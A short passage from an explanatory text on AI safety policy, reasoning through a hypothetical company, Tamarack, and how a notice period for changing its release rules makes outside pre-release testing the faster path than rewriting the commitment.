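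A notice period makes that choice easier. Under the fourth rule, version 5 would take effect on 14 April, so Tamarack would have to wait until then to release the model without outside testing. If it had started the tests when the result came in, it could have finished them by the end of March and released the model two weeks earlier. A notice period makes complying faster than changing the rule whenever it is longer than the delay that the old commitment requires. It would protect a one-year pause much less, because a company could give 30 days' notice and avoid the other eleven months.
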